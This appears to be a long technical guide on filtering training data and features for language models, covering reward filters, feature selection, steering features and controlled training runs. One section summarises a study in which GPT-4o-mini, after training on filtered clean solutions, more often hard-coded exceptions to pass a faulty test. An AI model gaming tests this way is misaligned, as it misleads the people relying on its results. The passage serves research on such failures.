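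That is good evidence that this procedure usually fails to reduce sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that the reward model makes it worse. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with the reward model and in 6 of 20 with unselected answers. By an exact test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The average increase was also small, at 1.5 points. To find out whether its own reward model was responsible, a team would need more runs and a control that chose at random from the same set of answers.

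### Reward-filtered data and random data of the same size

Atla made such a comparison with existing datasets instead of new answers. It wanted to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers. It suspected that four of its largest datasets were uneven in quality, so it scored their examples with a reward model called ArmoRM. For each dataset, Atla trained one model on the examples that passed the filter and another on a random selection of the same size (for instance, 20,000 each). It then tested how well each model's judgements matched reference judgements on data that neither model had seen.

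Filtering clearly improved some datasets and did much less for others. The team therefore set a separate threshold for each dataset and used the test runs to decide whether to include the filtered version. *Atla Selene Mini* doesn't establish why the benefit varied. One likely reason is that a reward model has little to remove from a dataset that is already fairly even in quality. Another is that ArmoRM rates how good an answer is, whereas a model learning to judge also needs examples of bad answers.

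The team also used a filter with a much narrower criterion. A language model had written critiques to accompany the judgements in the training data, and 0.8% of the critiques that the model being trained was meant to imitate supported a different judgement from the one they accompanied. The team used a second model to find these critiques, then removed them. A filter like this is unlikely to be mismatched, because it checks directly for the fault the team wanted to avoid. About 0.1% of the finished model's critiques contradicted their judgements.

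### Can a benchmark identify a good reward model?

Test runs are expensive, so many teams choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested how well this works for two uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties between equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

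Benchmark scores were a good guide to how well reward models did in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models choose the best answers. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark would probably be less useful for picking the best of a few leading models.

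The second use was reinforcement learning with PPO, in which a model repeatedly writes answers and training adjusts it towards higher scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, which had an average of 54.1. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. The averages of the models trained with them were close to the 60.3 that a comparable model had reached through direct preference optimisation.

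Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly helped. This happened when the reward model was built from a different model than the one being trained, even a fairly closely related one. Results were also worse when the two had learned from different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

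Rejection sampling falls between these two uses. It selects answers as best-of-N does, but then trains a model on them, and repeating the process makes it more like reinforcement learning. The 0.87 therefore applies to the selection step, but not necessarily to the resulting model.

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark and still have a bias that the benchmark doesn't test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in Africa and Mani's experiment, has the highest average score (84.1) in Malik and colleagues' list of leading reward models. But none of the benchmark's six areas specifically tests whether a reward model favours answers that agree with a mistaken user.

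### Selecting correct answers and strong teachers

In mathematics, a team can select solutions by whether the final answer is correct, which seems much safer than selecting by predicted preference. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this criterion in *OpenThoughts* while building a dataset of worked solutions for training reasoning models. A stronger model, the teacher, wrote 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions. The team applied various filters, drew 31,600 solutions from those that each filter kept, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

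| Filter on mathematics solutions | Average of eight tests | Mathematics tests only |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest solutions | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Solutions that a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

The verified solutions did worse than a random half. The 3.4-point gap in mathematics is more than twice its standard error of about 1.4, so it probably isn't due to chance. Some filters did better on science and code solutions, but none beat training on everything by enough to justify discarding data, and the team left answer filtering out of its final pipeline.

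Guha and colleagues don't explain why verification failed. One possible reason is that checking for correctness also selects easy questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, and the teacher solves 40% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones. Then only 31% of the correct solutions are for hard questions. In a separate experiment, they found that choosing difficult questions, or those that drew long responses, improved results in mathematics and code by 4% to 6% over choosing at random. Checking also discards wrong solutions to hard questions, which may contain a lot of useful reasoning. The checker was a language model and presumably made mistakes, so a more accurate one might do better.

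Teams also select answers by their source, usually choosing the teacher model with the best test scores. Guha and colleagues found that this can fail too. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, by as much as 23% on one, but students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions did better, by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 points with mathematics questions. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced much weaker students than either.

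QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's solutions may have been easier for the student to learn from. That would fit Malik and colleagues' finding about related reward models and Africa and Mani's finding that answers from a much larger model worked less well. But none of the three experiments separates the effect of a shared family from other differences between the models. Training a small student on a sample from each candidate teacher is a more reliable way to choose a teacher.

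### Clean answers that teach a model to cheat

A filter can remove every bad answer and still make the fault more common. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special exception for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

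1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected ones without hacks, and used a judge model to remove any hacks that remained. Azarbal also checked solutions by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 clean examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but left out the instruction that encouraged hacking.
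4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The model hacked more after training than before. Keeping the instruction in the training examples decreased hacking, as one would expect.

The filter judged only the final code, but the model also learned from the reasoning. In half of the clean examples, the reasoning mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. In one, the reasoning discussed adding a workaround for the wrong test, but the final solution was honest. With the instruction removed, training on these examples taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked to. Even a perfect detector of hacks in the code would have kept these examples, so the mismatch comes from the filter's criterion rather than its accuracy.

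The effect varied when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before the training. In every case, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The explanation is plausible but unproven without a test that trains on the code alone, leaving out the reasoning. Azarbal agreed with readers in the comments on the post that this would be a valuable further test.

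The dataset was also very small, and the team tested only one setting apart from a multiple-choice version of the task. They say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But developers sometimes generate answers with a special prompt and then remove the prompt before training, so that the model learns to behave as if it were still there. Developers who do this should treat the prompt as part of the data's source, even if every final answer passes the filter.

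### A checklist for auditing a reward filter

1. Write down what the selected answers are for, and list behaviours that the score might reward by accident. Include length, formatting, praise and agreement with a mistaken user.
2. Edit some answers so that only one of these features changes, for example by adding a paragraph of padding or reversing the user's stated opinion. Record how much the score changes.
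3. For a sample of prompts, have people label the highest-scoring answer and a random answer to the same prompt. Compare how often each behaviour appears in the two groups.
4. Look for prompts on which every answer has the same fault. The filter can't help there, so the team needs answers from another source.
5. Check which prompts the filter removed altogether. If they are mostly the difficult ones, or those where a user was wrong, keep the best answer to each prompt or set a quota.
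6. Read the reasoning as well as the final answers, and keep a record of the model and the exact prompt that produced them.
7. Train one model on the selected answers and another on one random answer per prompt, and compare both with the starting model. The random answers show what training on model-written text does, and the difference between the two trained models shows what the selection adds. Lambert's companion code includes matched pairs of this kind for school mathematics.
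8. Repeat the comparison with several seeds. With 20 runs, at least 15 have to move in the same direction before a simple sign test gives a probability below 0.05.
9. Test the trained models for the behaviours from step 1 and for compliance with harmful requests, using a different scorer from the one that selected the data. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 test prompts per model for an 80% chance of success.
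10. After each round, count the distinct answers to questions that have many good ones. Stop or bring in new answers if the number falls sharply.
11. Repeat the audit after changing the reward model, the model in training or its size.

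## Choosing features by one ranking and using them for another task

Developers select features as well as documents and answers. A *feature* here is any input a later step can use, such as a column in a table or a pattern of activity inside a language model. Keeping only the features that score highest is a form of filtering, and the score may have little to do with the task the features are for.

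### Large variance, no prediction

Principal component analysis is a standard way to shorten a long list of inputs. It finds the combination of inputs that varies most, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Analysts often keep the first few of these combinations, called components, and discard the rest.

Suppose two independent inputs have variances of 100 and 1, and the target equals the low-variance input. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, they are themselves the components:

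| Component | Variance | Share of total variance | Share of the target it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 99% | 0% |
| Second | 1 | 1% | 100% |

Keeping only the first component preserves 99% of the variance and loses everything about the target. More generally, if the target is a weighted sum of uncorrelated components, a component with variance *λ* and weight *b* accounts for this share of the target's variance:

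*b*²*λ* ÷ (variance of the target)

Ranking by *λ* alone works well if the weights are similar, and badly if a component with a small *λ* has a large *b*.

Rescaling the inputs to equal variance would fix this example but not the underlying problem. If two rescaled inputs have a correlation of 0.98, their sum has 99% of the variance and their difference has 1%, but the target may still depend on the difference. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives a real case. The height of the cloud base depends on humidity, which affects the gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures tend to rise and fall together, so the gap varies little. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was roughly this gap. It had 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor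 of cloud height.

Jolliffe was correcting a misconception that had spread through textbooks, even though Hotelling in 1957 and Massy in 1965 had already pointed out that the last component, the one with the least variance, can matter. Jolliffe found further examples in three published studies. In one, on predicting the onset of the monsoon, the most useful of ten components were the eighth, second and tenth, in that order. Because Jolliffe was looking for such cases, they show that the problem occurs in ordinary data but not how often. In the two best-known older examples, only high-variance components seemed to matter.

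### Two useless inputs that are perfect together

The obvious remedy is to rank inputs by how well each one predicts the target. This can still discard inputs that are useful only in combination, as with the exclusive-or function, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Input A | Input B | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, the target is 1 in half of cases whatever the value of A, and the same is true of B. Any ranking that scores inputs one at a time will therefore put both at the bottom, yet together they determine the target exactly. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses a version of this example and also shows that an input that predicts nothing on its own can make another input more useful.

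They suggest adding products of inputs to the list of candidates when interactions seem likely. If we write the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the product of A and B is −1 whenever the target is 1, and 1 whenever it is 0. A ranking of single candidates would then put the product first. But 1,000 inputs have 499,500 pairwise products, and with so many candidates some will match the target by chance.

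### Scoring features by the final task

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, contrast two approaches. A *filter method* selects features before training, without using the model that will learn from them. A *wrapper method* scores each set of features by how well that model performs with it:

1. Start with no features or with all of them.
2. Try adding or removing features. For each resulting set, train the model on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.
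3. Continue from the most accurate set, and stop when further changes no longer help.
4. Test the final choice on data that the search never used.

The FineWeb-Edu team chose its threshold for documents in much the same way.

Kohavi and John compared a wrapper with Relieved-F, a filter method that scores features by how well they distinguish similar examples that belong to different classes. The table shows average accuracy on eight real datasets for three learning methods.

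| Learning method | All features | Filter | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 86.5% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Decision tree (ID3) | 84.5% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.2% | 88.7% |

The wrapper's advantage over using all the features was small. Most of the filter's loss came from a single diabetes dataset, where it kept only about one feature in eight. A looser threshold might have avoided much of that loss.

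Wrappers need a lot of computation because *n* features form 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets, more than a million for 20 features. Even a search that tries only a small fraction of them can be slow. On a DNA dataset with 180 features, C4.5 took about 1.5 minutes to train once, while the wrapper took 46 hours on a 1990s workstation. The wrapper cut the features to 12 and raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.4%.

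A wrapper can also miss combinations if it adds features one at a time. Kohavi and John used an artificial dataset whose target depended on two pairs of inputs. The dataset also contained a decoy input that matched the target 75% of the time. The search picked the decoy and then stopped, since no single addition helped. ID3's accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. A more thorough search that began with all the features and removed some kept accuracy at 100%.

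Searching over feature sets can also overfit, because if the search tries enough sets, one will do well on the validation data by luck. With 100 examples of purely random data, the wrapper's accuracy estimate was 26% too high. The problem was much milder in datasets with more than 250 examples, but a separate test set is still necessary. Ranking features individually is less prone to overfitting and takes much less computation, so it remains a reasonable way to make a shortlist.

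### Features that detect and features that steer

The same choice arises inside language models. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. It has two parts:

*a* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

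The encoder turns the activity *x* into a list of feature activations *a*, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the name describes what the encoder responds to. Steering with a feature means raising its activation while the model writes, which adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activity. Adding that direction may not produce text about the concept that activates the feature.

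Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would favour most if it fed straight into the model's output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then took the highest-ranked token on the list and calculated

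*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is *P* with amplification minus *P* without it.

One feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both measures. High input scores were concentrated in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

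The charity could have this problem if it used one feature for two tasks. A feature that is active on distressed messages might be good for flagging them, but amplifying it to make replies more sympathetic could make the replies sound distressed instead.

### How much does the output score help?

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, steered text contained about twice as many of the listed tokens. Keeping the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. But the output score is based on the same 20 tokens, so this test partly measures what the features were selected for.

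AxBench, a steering benchmark, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the benchmark combines them. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
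| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's original results for sparse autoencoders, which were 0.191 and 0.140. The improvement over their own unfiltered results is smaller. The strictest filter multiplied that score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07. Each feature in the benchmark is also paired with a concept, so removing features removes concepts from the average. Someone who needs one of those concepts would have to find another feature for it.

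A result on a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, is less favourable to the output-score filter. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to describe what activates each feature and what the feature promotes, then chose features for steering from both descriptions. Averaged over different levels of strictness, this selection beat no filter by 23.2% and the output-score filter by 30.5%, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The descriptions still support distinguishing what activates a feature from what it promotes. Of 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had different meanings for the two. These meanings were usually related, as with a feature that responded to tourism and promoted names of destinations. In a few cases they seemed unconnected, as with one that responded to "progress" and promoted British forms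 such as "whilst".

### Can good detectors also steer?

The main disagreement comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), who found in *Steering LLMs?* that features chosen for detecting a topic can steer well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. They compared how often each feature was active in posts with and without a tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Their full method also required a minimum output score, but dropping that requirement made only a modest difference.

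The two studies measured detection differently. Arad and colleagues' input score is high for features that respond to particular words, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active throughout posts on a topic. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, while the original benchmark used the same strength for all features. A broad topic detector from the middle or late layers may well be a good candidate for steering, even if a detector of single words usually isn't.

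Research on directions other than autoencoder features supports keeping the two rankings separate. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) suggests why. Two directions each separated fake examples from real ones almost perfectly, yet they were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.11, where 1 means the same direction). Both were also nearly perpendicular to the direction that changed the output, with cosines of 0.12 and −0.06. If many directions can detect a concept, finding one of them does little to identify the direction that will change the output.

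Ranking features one at a time can also miss features that are useful only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with 100 features at a time. They kept the 50 that ranked highest by activation statistics and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws beat the ordinary top 100. A few could have done so by luck, but a method that deliberately added features similar to the top ones also improved results, usually by one to three percentage points. Autoencoders often split a concept among several similar features, and some of these can rank low despite being useful.

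### Measuring the overlap before discarding features

A team can find out whether a cheap ranking suits its task by scoring a small sample of features both ways. This takes less work than drawing a full score–goal curve:

1. Draw about 200 features at random from the candidates. For a rare concept, limit the candidates to features with some connection to it, or the sample may contain none that matter.
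2. Score each feature by the cheap criterion and by the final task. For steering, use several prompts, since *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a feature's effect can vary with context and even reverse.
3. Try several steering strengths and exclude garbled text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses 100 prompts and removes answers that are shorter than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row or are very improbable under the unsteered model.
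4. Count how many features are in the top quarter of both rankings. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses this measure to compare scores for training examples. Unrelated rankings share 25% on average, or 12.5 out of 50 here, and chance alone will usually give between 7 and 18.
5. Score the final task again with new prompts, and measure the overlap between the two sets of results. If the task's own rankings share only 60% of their top features, the cheap ranking can't be expected to do much better.

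If the quick and final rankings share 30 of their top 50 features, keeping only the quick ranking's top quarter would discard 20 of the 50 best features. The team could instead keep the top half and rescore those features on the final task. If the overlap is no better than chance, the team should drop the quick ranking. Overlap compares features one at a time, so even if it is high, the team should also test the chosen features together against an equal number drawn at random.

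## Showing by controlled training runs that the filter caused the loss

A model trained on filtered data can do worse than one trained on the whole pool because the filter removed text needed for the goal, because the model had less text overall, or because its training run happened to go badly. Comparing the two models can't separate these explanations, so a team has to train models on two further datasets and repeat every run several times.

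### Four datasets from one pool

| Dataset | How to make it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | Keep the whole pool | The result without a filter |
| Filtered data | Apply the filter | The result with the filter |
| Matched random control | Draw documents at random until they contain as many tokens as the filtered data | The effect of having less text |
| Inverse filter | Discard the documents that the filter would most favour until the same number of tokens is left | Whether the opposite selection has the opposite effect |

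The sizes should match in tokens because filters often remove documents of unusual length, as C4's word list did.

All the models have the same architecture and train for the same number of tokens. The *quantity effect* is the drop in performance from the full data to the random control, and the *composition effect* is the further drop from the random control to the filtered data. Atla's test of its reward filter measured only the composition effect, which was enough to judge the filter's selection.

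When models train on the same number of tokens, they go through the smaller datasets more times, and the repetition itself does harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that it makes training less efficient in models of up to 344 million parameters. The amount of harm depends on the training settings. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, 12.6-billion-parameter models scored 0.550 after one pass over their data and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. More than half of the drop that seemed to come from having less data therefore came from using a weight decay chosen for unrepeated data. If the planned run is too short to repeat even the filtered data, the full-data and random-control runs both train on random samples of the pool, so one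 set of runs can serve for both.

Duplicates can make the random control misleading. The same paper compared ways of cutting a 3.8-trillion-token dataset to 138 billion tokens. Models averaged 44.4 on 22 tasks when the team sampled documents individually, but 34.1 when it kept or dropped all copies of a document together. A filter also tends to keep or drop copies together, because they get nearly the same score. A control sampled document by document would therefore contain fewer duplicates than the filtered data, and the filter could look harmful only because it preserved them. Removing near-duplicates from the pool before making the four datasets avoids this problem.

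Each threshold needs its own random control and inverse filter, because the amount of text changes with the threshold. With three thresholds and six runs per dataset, the whole experiment takes 60 runs. If the composition effect grows as the filter gets stricter, that is further evidence that the filter caused it.

The team should test every model on all the goals it listed for the data, before and after identical fine-tuning. A gap between models that fine-tuning closes may not matter to users. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times makes that model's result more precise, but the repeats still count as one pretraining run.

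### A worked example

Suppose the charity wants to know whether a toxicity filter has made its model worse at recognising abuse. In this invented example, average accuracy after fine-tuning is 84.0% with the full data, 83.4% with the random control and 81.9% with the filtered data. The total loss is 2.1 points, of which 0.6 come from having less text and 1.5 from the filter's choice of text.

The inverse filter helps to interpret the 1.5-point difference. If models trained on the text it selects score above 83.4%, the original filter was probably removing text needed for detection. If they also score below 83.4%, the problem is more likely that any narrow selection leaves too little variety.

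The charity also has to rule out chance. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as a model's initial weights and the order of its data. Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation *s* of 0.8 points. With *n* seeds for each dataset, the test statistic is

*t* = difference ÷ (*s* × √(2/*n*))

| Seeds per dataset | *t* for the 1.5-point effect | *t* needed at the 5% level | Chance of detecting a true effect this large |
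|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.30 | 2.78 | 42% |
| 6 | 3.25 | 2.23 | 84% |

Three seeds are too few for a significant result, but six are enough. The quantity effect is much harder to establish, because detecting a true difference of 0.6 points with 80% probability would take about 29 seeds per dataset.

Estimating the seed variation only once takes less compute. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues trained ten models on one representative dataset and used the standard deviations from those runs for the other datasets. If the charity's 0.8 came from ten runs on one dataset, the *t* needed would fall to 2.26, and three seeds would just pass. This assumes that results vary equally between seeds on every dataset, which may be false.

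Testing many goals also raises the risk of a false positive. Five goals and four thresholds give 20 comparisons. If these were independent and tested at the 5% level, a filter that had no effect would still produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. The charity should choose its main comparison before training and confirm any unexpected results with new runs.

### Retraining the filter as well as the model

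A quality classifier also depends on random choices, including which documents it learns from. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. The trusted text for their classifiers included exam questions and answers to instructions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens of the text each classifier selected. They then retrained each language's classifier on a different sample of documents and trained another model on its selection. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

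| Language | No filter | Original classifier | Retrained classifier | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.54 | 40.89 | 40.13 | −0.76 |
| Spanish | 36.35 | 37.53 | 38.36 | +0.83 |
| Chinese | 40.24 | 41.90 | 41.78 | −0.12 |
| Arabic | 37.11 | 37.08 | 37.34 | +0.26 |

In French, they also kept the original classifier and changed only the language model's seed. Accuracy fell by 0.31 points, less than half the change from retraining the classifier. The filter's apparent benefit was 1.35 points with one classifier and 0.59 with the other.

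Turki and colleagues conclude that the classifier's sample matters more than the model's seed. The evidence is thin, because they made only one change of each kind in French. Even if both sources of variation were equally large, changing the sample would have an effect at least this much bigger than changing the seed about a quarter of the time. Training on different documents also changes the course of training, so the 0.76 presumably includes some ordinary variation between runs.

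The changes are still large enough to affect the paper's main comparison. A classifier trained on many languages beat the original Spanish classifier by 1.02 points but the retrained one by only 0.19. Turki and colleagues advise caution about their Arabic result for this reason, and the same caution applies to the Spanish result.

A team that wants to know whether a filtering recipe works should therefore retrain the filter with several seeds. If it trains *k* filters and *m* models on each filter's data, the variance of the filtered data's average result is

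σ<sub>filter</sub>²/*k* + σ<sub>model</sub>²/(*km*)

Suppose the charity's filter adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.8, on top of the 0.8 from the models' seeds. If the charity trains six models on data from one filter, the 1.5-point effect is only 1.6 times its true standard error. Training one model on data from each of six filters raises the ratio to 2.7 with the same number of language-model runs. With a single filter, the usual calculation would give 3.25 because it omits the variation between filters, which can't be measured from models trained on one filter's data. The 3.25 figure is valid only if the charity has already fixed the exact filter it will use.

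### How often small models pick the right data

Few teams have the compute for 60 training runs at full size, so most run experiments on small models and assume that the best dataset for those will also be the best at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this is true. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Several of the datasets differed only in their quality filter or its threshold.

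Across the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the dataset that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods that fitted curves to several model sizes and extrapolated did better for the same amount of computing. The 80% includes pairs with large differences, so a close contest between filtered data and a random control is probably harder to predict.

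Reliability also varied with the test. Results from very small models predicted the better dataset on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed much more computing, and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was close to unpredictable until the models were nearly as large as the target model. Small models often score near chance on hard tests, which hides differences between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by measuring the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. On two coding tests, this method raised the share of correct decisions from little better than chance to about 80%, but it didn't help on two mathematics tests.

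*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a way to choose tests in advance, using the same models. The method divides the spread of scores across datasets by how much a model's score fluctuates over its last five checkpoints (copies saved during training). Tests with a higher ratio in small models more often predicted which dataset would win at 1 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79).

Some of the errors come from the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of DCLM-Baseline, one of which had gone through stricter deduplication. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, reversed the ranking. They explain this with an approximation for a single step:

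change in loss on the goal ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*c*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the step suggested by the training data serves the goal, and *c* measures how sharply the loss curves along that step. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 3 and *c* = 40, and dataset B has *a* = 2 and *c* = 10. A lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (0.028 against 0.020), but B lowers it more at 0.1 (0.15 against 0.10).

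Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models' settings separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. But the large models had at most a billion parameters. Every model also saw its data only once, so the method may not work for filtered data that a model has to repeat.

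Running more seeds at one model size can't show whether the ranking changes at another. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example with Wikipedia-derived text. For a model with 35 million parameters, repeating the text 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. At 80 million parameters, 24 repeats gave the lower loss, by 0.139. A team needs to train models of at least two sizes to see whether a gap is widening, shrinking or heading towards a reversal.

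### When the best filter is no filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports the most extreme reversal, in which training on unfiltered web text eventually beat training on the output of any of the five filters. Mohri and colleagues used models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens.

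On the smallest sample, the lowest loss was 3.37, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole sample. The test text was all in English, but an English-language filter would have kept only 28.2% of that sample. The other 72% apparently helped the model more than the training time spent on it hurt.

The experiment had no matched random control, so this result doesn't show that the filters chose badly. The RefinedWeb filter kept 13% of the tokens, and a random 13% might have done even worse. Most likely, the filters improved the composition of the data, which helped at first, but reduced its quantity, which outweighed that benefit once the models had repeated the data enough. Mohri and colleagues partly addressed the shortage by giving the strictest filter about seven times as much text, but it still did worse than the unfiltered sample.

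The number of passes over the data before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text depended on the amount of data and the size of the model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it was about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models took fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered version of the largest sample than with RefinedWeb. The estimate that filtering would stop helping on the whole crawl at around 10<sup>30</sup> operations is a long extrapolation, since the crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample.

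*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training limited by compute, by data and by model size. A strict filter works well when compute is the limit, but it can fail when data is the limit, because the model has already trained on the best pages several times. When model size is the limit, poor pages take up capacity that could be used for good ones, so a filter can help however long training lasts.

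The 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* were limited by compute. They trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from a pool of 24 trillion, so even the top 10% contained enough text to train on without repetition, and models trained on filtered data did better. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* recommends using filters mainly to remove bad data at scale instead of picking out a tiny "golden" subset. This makes sense for a team that expects to run short of data but doesn't yet have the compute to train on everything.

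Mohri and colleagues illustrate the effect of model size with a simple linear model that can learn only *r* separate patterns and does best by learning those that reduce its error the most. Suppose that learning a junk pattern reduces error by 5 units, and learning two useful patterns reduces it by 4 and 1. A model that can learn only one pattern learns the junk, but if a filter removed the junk, it would learn the more valuable useful pattern. A model that can learn three patterns learns both useful ones anyway, so the filter makes no difference. This explains why junk stops harming large models, but not why it sometimes helps them.

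They also derive a condition for false text. Treat a model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training examples. Let *P* be the share of those examples with the correct answer, and let *w* and *c* be the shares of wrong and correct examples that a filter keeps. The filter then reduces the loss by

−ln(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *w*/*c*)

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the correct ones, and it can't help much if nearly all the examples are already correct. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages against exam questions. For astronomy, it found an average of 2.03 pages supporting the right answer and 0.14 contradicting it, so *P* was roughly 0.94. Even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only about 0.07.

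Mohri and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models, so these results cover only pretraining. Loss on educational text also doesn't measure whether unfiltered data affects a model's toxicity or its knowledge of weapons. A developer concerned about either still has reason to filter, however much computing it has.

### If full retraining costs too much

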